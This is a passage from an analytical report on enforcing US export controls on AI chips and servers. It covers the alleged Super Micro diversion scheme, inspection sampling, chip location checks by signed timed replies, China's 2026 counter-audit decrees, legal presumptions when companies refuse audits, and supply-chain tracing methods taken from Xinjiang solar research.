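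Super Micro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, held up shipments and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. Prosecutors say that Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted, and that Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to show that the buyer had enough data-centre space. They also allege that the group staged non-working replicas for Super Micro's auditors in August 2025 and for a Commerce Department inspection that December, after the real servers had gone to China.

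Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including a conspiracy to obstruct justice that was not among the original charges, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. A judge will sentence him in September 2027. The charges against Liaw and Chang remain unproven. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Chang has not appeared in court, according to *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026).

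Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027. The judge delayed it after Liaw's lawyer disclosed that Super Micro had received a grand jury subpoena for documents and that the company's response could help the defence (Rubenfeld, 2026, *Supermicro co-founder's US trial delayed after company receives subpoena*). Super Micro, which is not a defendant, said in August that its current senior leaders had not known of the scheme.

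Singapore and Taiwan are also investigating. Singapore's home affairs ministry said on 13 November that Super Micro had given its inquiry only limited cooperation, which the company disputes, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*. Taiwanese prosecutors detained an Nvidia employee in July on suspicion of falsifying business documents. They relied on fraud laws because selling restricted chips to China was not itself a crime in Taiwan, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal*.

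### What an inspector has to identify independently

During a visit, an inspector can verify only what can be confirmed without relying on the buyer. The buyer supplies the box labels, the stock list printed at the warehouse and the lease from its files, so comparing them with one another shows only whether the buyer's paperwork is consistent. The list of serial numbers should come from the manufacturer and the lease from the landlord.

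A technician can read the numbers on the boards, then switch the server on and query the processors for their identifiers. Recent Nvidia data-centre processors also hold a secret key, fixed in the chip during manufacture, that they can use to sign a message. Nvidia can check the signature, and copying the label is not enough to forge one.

The inspector does not need to open every machine, but the inspector, not the host, must choose which ones to open. Suppose a warehouse holds 200 servers and a fifth of them are replicas. By the same formula that applies to teardown samples, the chance that ten machines picked at random include at least one replica is 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89 percent. If every machine is a replica, opening one is enough. If the host picks the ten, the inspector learns almost nothing about the other 190.

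Advance notice also makes visits less effective, because the buyer can move goods in or out beforehand, and BIS normally has to announce its checks to get in. Nvidia may get in more easily, since it can make access a condition of sale. Tom's Hardware reported in July that the company had shortened the list of firms it sells to and, at the White House's urging, was sending staff to customers' data centres. But Nvidia has a commercial interest in finding nothing wrong, and outsiders learn only what it chooses to publish.

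### The November 2026 rule on data centres

Even a perfect count of servers would not show who uses them over the internet. BIS addressed remote server rentals by Chinese companies in an interim final rule announced on 16 November 2026. The rule takes effect before BIS has considered public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

The licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from Macau or arms-embargoed countries applies above 12 million units of total processing performance. That measure is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or about 15,800 units, so some 760 of them reach the threshold. The limit covers access through intermediaries, and data centres that share work are counted together. BIS considers applications case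 by case, according to Legal 500. The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops.

The rule also applies after delivery. If a data centre full of previously exported chips later starts serving such customers above the threshold, it needs authorisation. The Vanguard USA reports that operators already doing so have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that BIS maintains that a 2023 rule against exporting chips "for an entity" based in China already covered renting, although the rule did not expressly mention it. If that interpretation stands, an old rental contract could be evidence of a violation.

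The five countries added to the licensing list include Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the buyers in most of the large cases were based. This helps investigators mainly because the license application must name an end user and a destination before the goods move. An officer can check those details in advance, and anyone who later visits the site can compare them with what they find.

The reporting duties fall mostly on companies. Exporters must tell a buyer that any later change to restricted use needs authorisation. BIS also expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns those customers directly or indirectly. If the operator cannot or will not supply this information, the exporter must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping, according to National Law Review. US-headquartered companies avoid the new country licences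 only if they report. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their power use.

Outsiders could check little of this.

| What a company reports | What an outsider could compare it with |
|---|---|
| The recipient's headquarters are in the United States | Company registers and stock-exchange filings |
| The number of chips delivered to a site | Import records, which Malaysia, Indonesia and Singapore keep closed |
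| A customer has no Chinese parent | Company registers, unless a nominee hides the owner |
| Restricted customers use less than the threshold | Nothing public; the operator holds the usage logs |
| A Malaysian site's imports and power use | The grid company's meters and customs data, if the government publishes or shares them |

A rental at the threshold is too small to detect from electricity use. At about 1.3 kilowatts per processor, 760 H100s draw roughly one megawatt, or 1 percent of the load of a 100-megawatt site. An operator could rent that many to a Chinese company without visibly changing the building or its power use. Officials could demand the logs and billing records, and payments in the Chinese company's accounts might contradict them. The advance payments by Alibaba's subsidiary show that large rentals can leave such traces.

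### Measuring distance by the speed of a reply

A location check lets a manufacturer or an official find out where a chip is without sending anyone. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends it back, and the server checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Nobody can prepare the response in advance because the number is new each time, and another machine cannot respond in the chip's place because only the chip should hold the key.

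Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 kilometres a second, or 200 kilometres a millisecond. The signal has to travel both ways, so the greatest possible distance is:

distance = 200 km × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The chip is probably much closer, because cables rarely run straight and the equipment needs time to respond. If the equipment takes 2 milliseconds and the cable is 50% longer than the straight-line distance, the chip is about 530 kilometres away. Delays can only make a chip look farther away than it is, so a fast reply is strong evidence that the chip is nearby, but a slow one may just be caused by a busy network.

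The server's position matters as much as the reply time. The table shows what replies would establish about mainland China, including the island of Hainan.

| Reply time | Greatest distance | Server in Singapore | Server in Bangkok |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | China ruled out | China ruled out |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | China ruled out | Southern Yunnan still possible |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | Southern Hainan just possible | Guangzhou and Chengdu possible |

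The Chinese border is a little over 800 kilometres from Bangkok, so a check on a Thai data centre would need a reply within about 8 milliseconds to rule out China, or a second server south of the data centre. With several servers, the chip must lie where the circles around them all overlap. These distances assume that the signal travels through fibre. Radio waves travel through air at almost 300,000 kilometres a second, so if someone could have built a special radio link, a 10-millisecond reply shows only that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres.

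The reply directly shows only where the key is, which is also where the chip is unless someone has copied the key out of it. It does not show who owns the chip, who is using it, or where it was last month. A processor in Johor that a Chinese company rents through an intermediary still passes the test, so the November rule needs different evidence. A chip that is switched off, still in its box, or kept offline for security gives no reply.

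### Nvidia's software and the Chip Security Act

Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had privately demonstrated optional software that customers could install to monitor their processors, and that it could estimate the processors' location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers. Blackwell chips were to get the feature first. Honest customers might install the software to manage thousands of machines, but smugglers would not, so it can confirm the location of chips only when customers cooperate.

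The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, would require some form of check on exported advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March 2026. Manufacturers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. Congressional leaders have now agreed to put the bill into the annual defence act with minimal changes. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed gave it on 3 December. Congress has passed a defence act every year for half a century, but it has not yet voted on this one, so the bill is not law.

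The bill lets the Commerce Department choose the method. The options include site inspections, company statements and timed replies from the chip, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Company statements are much weaker evidence than the other two, because they come from the party under suspicion. In the committee's version, the department has up to a year to impose the requirement, and inspections need only be "periodic". Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as with nuclear sites, so that a company has no time to move anything. The Super Micro allegations support this argument.

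The Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review in November that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said they had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. The physics is simple and recent chips already have the signing keys, so infeasibility is a weak objection for Blackwell, though a stronger one for older processors.

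Security is a more serious objection. Attackers can probe any function that responds to outside messages, and foreign buyers may suspect that a chip that can report its location can also be shut down remotely. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged backdoors in the H20, and Nvidia answered that its chips contain no backdoors or kill switches. Supporters can reply that the check only needs to sign a random number and doesn't require the ability to control the chip. That holds for a narrow design whose code outside experts can inspect, but it is less reassuring for a general monitoring program that also collects data on performance and faults.

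Privacy depends on the same design choice. Exact positions would reveal how many processors a cloud company has at each site, which competitors would like to know. But the check doesn't need exact positions, so the server's operator could tell BIS only whether each chip was inside its permitted area. Somebody still has to hold the serial numbers and reply times. If Nvidia holds them, a journalist or foreign customs service could not query a chip without the company's help, and the manufacturer would again hold the evidence.

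The messages would cost almost nothing to send because each is tiny. The expense lies in running secure servers near the data centres and following up on chips that fail to respond. If a million exported chips had to respond once a day and 0.1 percent failed to because of repairs, network faults or a move, 1,000 chips would miss the check each day. Many would share a server or respond the next morning, but even if only one in a hundred needed a visit, BIS would have to make 3,650 extra checks a year, twice as many as all the checks it made in fiscal 2025.

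## Why access is refused, and what the law then presumes

End-use checks, trace requests and location checks all depend on cooperation. Companies refuse to cooperate for several reasons, some unrelated to diversion. Governments have responded with laws that penalize the refusal itself or attach a presumption to it.

### Grounds for refusing

Many companies say that an answer would give away trade secrets. Foundries have good reason to protect their process recipes, defect rates and customer lists, because an auditor who has seen them might later work for a competitor. But this objection rarely applies to everything an auditor asks. A foundry can confirm that it made a particular wafer lot without showing how. In American trade cases, protective orders let one company's lawyers read a rival's confidential costs but forbid them to pass the figures to their client. Secrecy alone does not justify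 turning away an independent auditor who would work under such terms.

Other companies point to contracts with their customers. Confidentiality clauses usually exempt disclosures required by law, so a manufacturer that cannot answer a letter from Conflict Armament Research may have to provide the same information under subpoena. Gigabyte declined to name the buyer of the rack in Shanghai, citing only its own policy, which it can change at any time.

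Sometimes the investigator has no jurisdiction. An American official cannot demand a Singapore company's records under export controls that Singapore does not enforce. But Singapore's police can seize records to prove fraud, so the case against Aperia can produce many of the documents that an export-control case would need. Even a conviction might not reveal where the servers went. Prosecutors might also struggle to prove deception if a seller's own staff knew the truth.

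A company with nothing to hide may also refuse because its government forbids it to answer. China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without official approval. A Chinese data centre that sent BIS its asset register without permission would risk breaking that law. The provision does not cover private buyers and investigators, but other rules can. In 2023 Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, about $1.5 million for conducting surveys without a permit.

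### China's two decrees of April 2026

On 7 April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published two decrees that bear on supply chain investigations. Decree 834 concerns supply chain security, and Decree 835 is meant to counter foreign laws that, in China's view, reach improperly beyond their own territory.

Zhong Lun's *China Upgrades Regulations on Industrial & Supply Chain Security* includes an English translation of Decree 834. Article 13 requires officials to act against anyone who breaks Chinese laws, regulations or departmental rules by investigating supply chains or collecting information about them within China. The article sets no penalty of its own and does not define "information collection".

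Lawyers disagree about how much Article 13 changes. Zhong Lun, a Chinese law firm, calls it a ban on unauthorised audits and warns that it may make audits required by Western governments illegal. Paul Hastings' *China Expands Legal Toolkit to Counter Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* says it is relevant to supplier audits, origin tracing and export-control checks. Steptoe reads it as a cross-reference that adds no new prohibition, so an audit would be unlawful only if it broke an existing law, such as those on data security, personal information or counter-espionage.

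The wording supports Steptoe's reading, because the article applies only when the collector has broken some other rule. But those other rules are broad, and a buyer who asks a Shenzhen board maker for a list of its chip suppliers cannot be sure that officials will see the list as ordinary commercial information. Steptoe itself expects some Chinese suppliers to become less willing to cooperate. Even if Steptoe's reading is correct, an investigator gets no answer if the supplier follows its lawyer's advice to ignore the questionnaire.

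Buyers normally respond to a refused audit by threatening to take their business elsewhere, which Article 15 can make risky. Under Article 15, Chinese authorities may investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal transactions or discriminates in a way that causes, or threatens, substantial harm to China's supply chain security. They can copy its documents, restrict its trade and investment, and forbid people in China to deal with it. Article 16 obliges everyone in China to carry out such measures. A small buyer that drops one fan supplier is unlikely to meet the threshold of substantial harm, but a large server brand that drops every supplier using a particular foundry might.

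Article 13 covers only activity within China, so a teardown in Canada or a search of Indian shipment records falls outside it. Steptoe adds that such rules generally do not apply in Hong Kong unless the authorities specifically implement them there. Decree 835 may reach further, because its Article 4 asserts Chinese jurisdiction over conduct with an "appropriate connection" to China, a term the decree does not define (Jones Day, *Caught in the Crossfire*, 2026).

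Decree 835 gives China's justice ministry the lead in deciding which foreign measures are improper. According to Steptoe, the authorities can then order people not to carry out such a measure and can put foreigners who promote it on a "malicious entity list", with penalties that include entry bans and asset freezes. A company can apply for permission to comply with the foreign measure. Chinese companies that suffer losses can sue whoever carried it out, as they already could under an earlier law. Zhong Lun cites a Nanjing case in which a Chinese company recovered more than 80 million yuan from a foreign partner that had stopped paying because of another country's sanctions.

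The Commerce Ministry issued detailed procedures for Decree 834 on 22 June. CISTEC's *産業チェーン・サプライチェーン安全調査工作弁法について* (2026), a commentary by a Japanese trade-control body, translates them in full. Chinese companies can submit evidence and ask for an investigation. Officials may question the parties, copy documents, take samples and inspect sites, including sites abroad unless the country concerned objects. If a party withholds information or obstructs the inquiry, Article 12 lets the ministry decide the case using the facts it already has. CISTEC worries that officials might treat a foreign government's objection to a visit as non-cooperation by the company. Akin Gump's *China's Mechanism for Industrial and Supply Chain Resilience and Security* (2026) advises companies to use their right to submit a defence and to request talks between the governments.

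### How China has used its powers

China has taken several public actions since April, but the main ones rest on Decree 835 or on older laws.

| Date in 2026 | Action | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2 May | Ban on complying with US sanctions on five Chinese companies over Iranian oil | Older blocking rules |
| 15 May | Ban on helping an EU subsidy inquiry into Nuctech | Decree 835 |
| 5 August | Ban on dealing with six US organisations | Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law |
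| 19 August | Ban on helping an EU inquiry into JD.com | Decree 835 |

The May order on sanctions was China's first blocking order, according to CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox*. The order on Nuctech, which makes luggage and body scanners, is closer to a refused audit because the dispute was about information. AsiaOne's *China orders entities not to comply with EU probe into Nuctech* reports that the justice ministry accused the EU of demanding "extensive and non-essential information within China". The European Commission replied that its requests were standard and that its rules apply to companies of any nationality. After the order, Nuctech could no longer answer freely, so its silence became much weaker evidence that it had received subsidies.

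In August the ministry reached the same conclusion about an inquiry into the retailer JD.com's proposed takeover of the German company Ceconomy, according to Xinhua's *China says EU's probe into e-commerce giant JD.com unlawful* (2026).

The 5 August ban targeted organisations that supply evidence of origin. Xinhua's *China announces countermeasures against six U.S. entities* (2026) lists Applied DNA Sciences, Stratum Reservoir, Altana Technologies, the Responsible Business Alliance, Verite and Human Rights in China. Their services include DNA tagging, isotope tests, supply chain maps and labour audits. The Responsible Business Alliance matters most for servers, because electronics companies, including Dell, founded it to run a common code of conduct for their suppliers.

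Mondaq's *China Blacklists Six U.S. Supply Chain Tracing Providers* notes that the order cites no particular audit or test and does not define the "transactions" or "cooperation" it forbids. Altana and the alliance have said that their work outside China is unaffected. But a Chinese factory that admits one of the alliance's auditors now has reason to fear it is breaking the law.

On 30 November, three US government bodies warned American companies about six Chinese decrees, including 834 and 835. They said that audits and due diligence could lead to penalties under Decree 834 (Stan, *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees*, 2026). The advisory requires nothing of companies (Martin, *Trump admin warns on rising risks as China rules target supply chains*). China's commerce ministry answered that the rules are defensive and that companies that obey the law have nothing to worry about (Xinhua,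 *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China*, 2026). The American warning comes from one side in a trade dispute and describes what could happen. The Chinese assurance doesn't help much either, since companies are unsure which audits are lawful.

### The Unverified List and two periods of 60 days

BIS responds to a blocked end-use check by using its Unverified List, which names foreign companies that it cannot confirm, for reasons outside the US government's control, are genuine and reliable recipients of American goods. Listing requires no evidence of diversion. Exporters can no longer use licence exceptions for shipments to a listed company, must file an electronic record of each shipment, and must obtain a signed statement in which the company agrees, among other things, to cooperate with checks.

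Before October 2022, a company could stay on the Unverified List for years if its government kept refusing checks. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then set a timetable. If a foreign government prevents a check for 60 days after BIS requests it, BIS moves to put the company on the Unverified List. If the government prevents the check for another 60 days, BIS starts the process of adding the company to the Entity List, where exporters need a licence and often have little chance of getting one. The sequence takes at least 120 days, which gives the company enough time to move its servers.

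The policy soon produced access in China. In December 2022 BIS removed 25 Chinese companies from the Unverified List because China's commerce ministry had cooperated and American officers had completed their checks. BIS also moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List because it had been unable to check them. The threat may have worked in China because the government wanted its companies to keep buying American technology, whereas Russia, already under heavy sanctions, had much less to lose.

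The timetable also works only if BIS staff apply it. They left 13 Chinese companies off the watch list after unsatisfactory checks, so a company's absence from the list does not show that it passed a check.

### Adverse facts available

American trade law has more developed rules for missing records. The Commerce Department investigates whether foreign companies sell goods in the United States below fair value or with the help of subsidies, and sets extra duties if they do. The evidence is in the companies' own ledgers, which the department cannot force them to open.

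If a party withholds information, misses a deadline, obstructs the inquiry or supplies figures that officials cannot verify, the law lets the department fill the gap with "facts otherwise available". If the party also failed to cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may choose the facts least favorable to that party. Officials and lawyers call this "adverse facts available". When the department relies on outside information, such as the allegations of American competitors, it generally has to corroborate that information as far as practicable.

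Suppose American makers of server cases allege that Chinese rivals sell 60 percent below fair value. One Chinese maker provides its full records, and the department calculates a rate of 12 percent. Another withholds the ledger of one of its three factories. The department may set the second maker's rate at 60 percent, if it finds some support for that figure. Nobody has measured the true rate, which might be 12, 40 or 70 percent. The duty results from withholding the ledger, so an investigator would be mistaken to cite the 60 percent later as evidence of the company's prices.

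Article 12 of China's June measures resembles the first of these two steps. It lets the ministry decide on the information it has, but does not expressly tell officials to choose the facts worst for a party that withholds information. Still, if a server brand refuses to show Chinese officials why it dropped a supplier, the only facts on file could be those the supplier provided.

### The Uyghur Act's presumption

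Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, US customs officers presume that anything made wholly or partly in China's Xinjiang region, or by a company on the act's own list, involved forced labour. They refuse it entry unless the importer proves otherwise. The act covers inputs, so it can apply to the aluminium and copper in a server as well as the finished machine. The Department of Homeland Security added 43 companies to the list on 31 July 2026, some of them in the aluminium and copper industries, bringing the total to 187. Newsroom America reported the addition of three genomics companies in October.

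An importer can argue that the goods have no connection with Xinjiang or a listed company, or accept the connection and prove by "clear and convincing" evidence that there was no forced labour. Mondaq's *New Compliance Tools* describes customs guidance, issued in June 2026, that gives the importer 30 days to respond if officers only suspect a connection. If officers have established one, they exclude the goods, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

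Under the same guidance, customs treats the whole submission as insufficient if information is missing for even one supplier in the chain, and it will not accept affidavits alone or redacted documents, according to Mondaq's *CBP Just Rewrote The Forced Labor Rulebook*. A complete set of answers is as hard to get for a product with many suppliers as it is for the chips in a server. A supplier's refusal does not excuse the importer. Since August, a Chinese supplier may refuse because its government has forbidden it to work with the importer's auditor.

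Enforcement figures are hard to compare. FashionUnited's *From UFLPA to DPP* reports more than 18,000 shipments stopped for review, worth about $3.81 billion. The Department of Homeland Security says customs has denied entry to more than 24,300 shipments worth nearly $1 billion. Customs cannot have turned away more shipments than it stopped, so the two totals must measure different things. FashionUnited reports that customs began counting individual import transactions instead of whole entries this year, so one mixed container would count as several cases.

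The dollar values are probably a better guide. If both totals cover the same period, customs has turned away about a quarter of the goods by value. FashionUnited reports that customs stopped more than 13,000 shipments of clothing, footwear and textiles, of which 62 percent were denied, 34 percent were released and 4 percent were pending. It also reports a much lower release rate for all goods in fiscal 2025, when 6.5 percent of about 7,325 held shipments entered the country.

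FashionUnited gives no separate rate for electronics, and none of these rates can substitute for one. Even a correct rate for electronics would be a poor guide to servers, because the category's share of the goods stopped in the act's first years, the largest by value, was mainly due to solar panels. The clothing figures do show that a detention is not a finding, since customs eventually released about a third of the shipments.

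### Companies that a listed company owns

BIS has also tried to extend its restrictions automatically to subsidiaries. Under its affiliates rule of September 2025, a foreign company faces the same restrictions as its owners if companies on the Entity List, or on certain other US lists, own at least half of it. Dechert's *BIS Affiliates Rule* (2026) explains that the rule adds together the stakes of listed owners and counts stakes held through intermediate companies.

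Suppose a listed company owns 60 percent of a Hong Kong holding company, which owns 50 percent of a data centre operator in Malaysia. The rule would cover the operator even though the listed company's economic share of it is 30 percent, because the holding company is itself restricted and owns half of the operator. An exporter would have to know both stakes, and the second stake may appear only in a register that outsiders cannot search or under a nominee's name.

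The Affiliates Rule is suspended until 10 January 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first suspended it for one year in November 2025, and the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension days before it was due to end on 9 November 2026. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) links the extension to the trade truce with China, in which the United States suspended the rule and China suspended export restrictions on rare earths. BIS can still list a subsidiary by name, as it did with Alibaba's Apex.

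The rule added a "red flag" requiring exporters who know of a listed owner to find out how much it owns. This requirement is probably suspended, because the official notice suspends the rule's changes to part 732 of the export regulations, which contains the list of red flags. Crowell & Moring, however, maintains that it still applies. Exporters still have a general duty to look into signs of diversion, so a buyer's refusal to name its owners remains a warning sign.

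### How much a refusal proves

A legal presumption determines which side loses when evidence is missing, but when customs turns away a shipment on that basis, nobody learns anything more about which factory made the parts. Investigators sometimes treat a company's refusal of an audit as evidence, but it is evidence only if companies with something to hide refuse more often than others do.

Suppose one company in ten has something to hide, and 95 percent of those refuse an audit. The table shows how the probability that a refusing company has something to hide depends on how often the other companies refuse.

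| Share of other companies that refuse | Chance that a refusing company has something to hide |
|---|---|
| 10% | 51% |
| 40% | 21% |
| 80% | 12% |

A refusal raises the probability that a supplier is guilty from 10 percent to about half when few honest companies refuse, but hardly changes it when a government makes most of them refuse. The Chinese rules therefore block individual audits and also make refusals less informative, because a guilty supplier can give the same excuse as an honest one.

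Penalties for withholding records then fall on companies that cannot lawfully share them. A Chinese board maker may have perfect records, but if it cannot lawfully share them, it will lose American customers just as a board maker with no records will. The customers face legal risks too. According to Akin Gump, a company that stops dealing with a Chinese supplier to comply with US rules risks an investigation in China, while one that continues risks fines or prosecution in the United States.

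Without a presumption against companies that refuse to answer, a supplier with banned chips in its boards would do best to ignore every letter from officials, and a supplier that paid to document its parts would gain nothing by it. The supplier can also produce the records far more cheaply than anyone else can reconstruct them. A presumption doesn't establish any facts, but it gives companies a reason to collect them, because an importer that wants its goods released has to give customs a map of its supply chain. In a dumping case in 2000, a US appeals court said adverse inferences are meant to give companies an incentive to cooperate, not to impose punitive or uncorroborated duty rates. Congress loosened that limit in 2015 by allowing the Commerce Department to pick the highest available rate without estimating what the company would have paid had it cooperated.

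The Chinese checks of late 2022 suggest that the incentive can work on governments as well as companies. It is less certain to work now that China has its own means of retaliation. The August ban on the six American organisations came five days after Washington expanded the Uyghur Act list, and the Chinese ministry's spokesperson linked the two.

Subsidy cases suggest a way to limit the harm to companies when a government refuses to cooperate. The US Commerce Department repeatedly asked the Chinese government for details of a programme that lends money to foreign buyers of Chinese goods, but the government refused. The department therefore presumed that certain exporters had benefited, although their American customers had declared that they never used the loans. The US Court of International Trade sent several such decisions back, including cases on tyres and solar panels in 2018, because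 the department had not adequately explained why it could not check the customers' declarations without the government's answers.

BIS could apply the same reasoning to a data centre whose government blocks a visit, and let the operator offer other evidence, such as signed and timed replies from its chips. In China, an operator might need official approval to send even those.

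## Methods taken from cotton, solar panels and minerals

Investigators of forced labour in China's Xinjiang region were refused audits years before investigators of AI chips were. In 2020 several international auditing firms stopped inspecting factories there, partly because workers could not speak freely. Customs officers and importers still had to find out which shirts and solar panels contained material from the region. Companies that buy metals from central Africa had faced a similar problem in the 2010s. Each of the resulting methods relies on a physical or commercial fact about the goods, such as cotton taking up local water as it grows. A method can help trace AI hardware only if chips share the fact it relies on or have an equivalent.

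### Researching suppliers from a desk

*Know Your Supply Chains* (Murphy, 2023) describes how Murphy and her colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University trace suppliers in Xinjiang without going there. They start with the supplier's registered name in its own language, which many buyers and auditors admit they don't have. A Chinese company's business licence gives this name and an 18-digit code whose third to eighth digits show where the company registered. If the supplier won't send its licence, researchers can usually find the name at the bottom of the Chinese version of its website.

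The researcher then looks up the supplier's parent and subsidiaries in company registers and annual reports. A clothing maker in eastern China may truthfully say that it has no factory in Xinjiang while a sister company spins its yarn there. Annual reports often name a company's five largest suppliers and the share it buys from each. Some companies have recently replaced the names with "Supplier 1" and "Supplier 2", so the researcher also reads older reports.

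Because China's customs records are closed, the researchers use those of other countries. They can follow Chinese yarn to a mill in Indonesia, the mill's fabric to a clothing factory in India, and the clothes to the United States. Murphy writes that such records have often contradicted what suppliers told their customers.

A web search for the supplier's Chinese name together with the Chinese word for Xinjiang can reveal its part in state labour programmes, because many companies advertised their participation as patriotic. Pages that get many foreign visitors tend to disappear, so the researcher saves each page with a public archiving service straight away. A screenshot would not prove that the page had existed.

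These methods depend on companies publishing facts about themselves, which some companies in the AI hardware trade do. All Eyes on Wagner used a website, a company register and shipment records to link a Vietnamese exporter of Nvidia processors to a listed Chinese manufacturer. But a reseller of restricted chips can be harder to research than a factory in Xinjiang, which is a large fixed site whose owner once wanted publicity. The reseller may be little more than a registration and a bank account, and has good reason to avoid attention. Desk research on AI hardware is therefore better for finding out who owns a buyer than what the buyer received.

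### Polysilicon from Xinjiang

Solar panels start as quartz. A furnace turns the quartz into metallurgical-grade silicon, which is about 99 percent pure, and a chemical plant refines that into polysilicon. Other factories melt the polysilicon into ingots, slice the ingots into wafers, turn the wafers into solar cells and assemble the cells into panels. Chips start the same way, with purer polysilicon.

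Murphy and Elimä's *In broad daylight* (2021) traced this chain through corporate documents. They found that all four of Xinjiang's major polysilicon makers had joined state labour-transfer programmes or used suppliers linked to them, according to *Statement on Evidence of Uyghur Forced Labour in Global Solar Supply Chains* (2021) by IPAC, an international group of legislators. They linked another 90 Chinese and international companies to the programmes through their supply chains. Xinjiang then made about 45 percent of the world's solar-grade polysilicon. The four largest panel makers, JinkoSolar, JA Solar, Trina Solar and LONGi, each bought from at least one of the four polysilicon makers, according to the Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Shocking New Report Exposes Solar Industry’s Reliance on Uyghur Forced Labour*. The university published the companies' responses in a separate file.

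The follow-up, *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023), rated how exposed ten solar panel makers were to Xinjiang. Crawford is a chemical engineer, and he used his decades of experience in the silicon industry to fill gaps in the documents. For example, a polysilicon plant in a province that makes little metallurgical-grade silicon has to buy it elsewhere, and probably buys some from Xinjiang, the largest producer. The researchers rated a product "very high" only if a document showed that part of it came from Xinjiang, and "high" if they could not find out where some of its polysilicon came from.

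By 2022 Xinjiang's share of polysilicon had fallen to about 35 percent as new plants opened elsewhere, but most panels were still exposed to the region. Most of the ten companies either did not respond to the researchers or cited Chinese laws on sanctions and espionage. One company, Maxeon, sent further evidence, and the researchers revised their assessment of it in November 2023.

The solar industry also began to publish less about its suppliers. Canadian Solar gave some information about its suppliers of ingots, wafers and cells in its annual report for 2021, but none in its report for 2022. Murphy and Babur Ilchi of the Campaign for Uyghurs, writing for the Modern Slavery PEC, a British research centre, said that most manufacturers had reacted to the 2021 findings by becoming less transparent. Loan filings like those that led Bloomberg to servers in Shanghai could also become less detailed,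 because borrowers now have a reason to leave out serial numbers. Investigators should therefore archive the filings they find.

Treating an unknown source as a likely Xinjiang source made sense because Xinjiang's share was large. If 35 percent of polysilicon supply comes from the region and a panel maker picks three suppliers at random, the chance that at least one is there is 1 − 0.65^3, or about 73 percent. PRC-based foundries, however, made only about 2.8 percent of the chips in the products that BIS surveyed, so three randomly chosen chips have an 8 percent chance of including one of theirs. If an investigator rated every server with an undocumented chip as "high" risk, the ratings would mostly reflect the industry's poor record-keeping.

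### Suppliers with a clean line and a tainted line

Several of the largest panel makers responded to the US import ban by setting up separate production lines that they say use no material from Xinjiang. These lines made up only 7 to 14 percent of the Chinese companies' capacity, according to Crawford and Murphy. The companies kept buying from suppliers with links to Xinjiang for their other products.

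Such an arrangement can easily mislead a buyer. Suppose a supplier can make 1,000 units a month on its clean line and 4,000 on its other lines. Three customers each order 500 clean units for the same month, and the supplier promises them to all three. Each customer would find a real clean line if it visited, but at least 500 of the 1,500 units must have come from somewhere else. No customer can detect this without knowing what the supplier promised the others.

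One remedy is to compare capacity at each production step. Bernreuter Research, a firm that studies the polysilicon market, notes in *New report* that most of the Chinese companies' separate plants in Southeast Asia had more capacity to assemble panels than to make the cells or wafers for them. If a plant can assemble 10 gigawatts of panels a year but make only 6 gigawatts of cells, it has to bring in the other 4 to run at full capacity, probably from China. Bernreuter Research doubts that all the cells brought in contained only non-Chinese polysilicon.

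A disclosure by one company can also undermine another's claim. In July 2023 US customs detained LONGi panels whose polysilicon came from the Chinese company Tongwei. Hoshine, a maker of metallurgical-grade silicon in Xinjiang, had named Tongwei as a customer.

Split supply lines are possible in AI hardware too. A server brand could build machines without SMIC chips for US agencies and use SMIC chips in those for other buyers. A data centre operator could show inspectors one hall of servers and rent out another. A foundry can serve permitted and restricted buyers on the same machines without knowing it, as the Sophgo orders at TSMC suggest.

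Chips are easier to keep apart than silicon, though. Producers often blend silicon from different places, and Crawford and Murphy knew of no polysilicon plant that could fully isolate one source from another. Building one could cost two to three times as much. They therefore treated all of a plant's output as containing Xinjiang silicon if the plant bought any. A die stays separate from other dies, and its wafer lot never changes. If two customers compared the serial numbers that a supplier or data centre had shown them, they would notice any machine that appeared on both lists.

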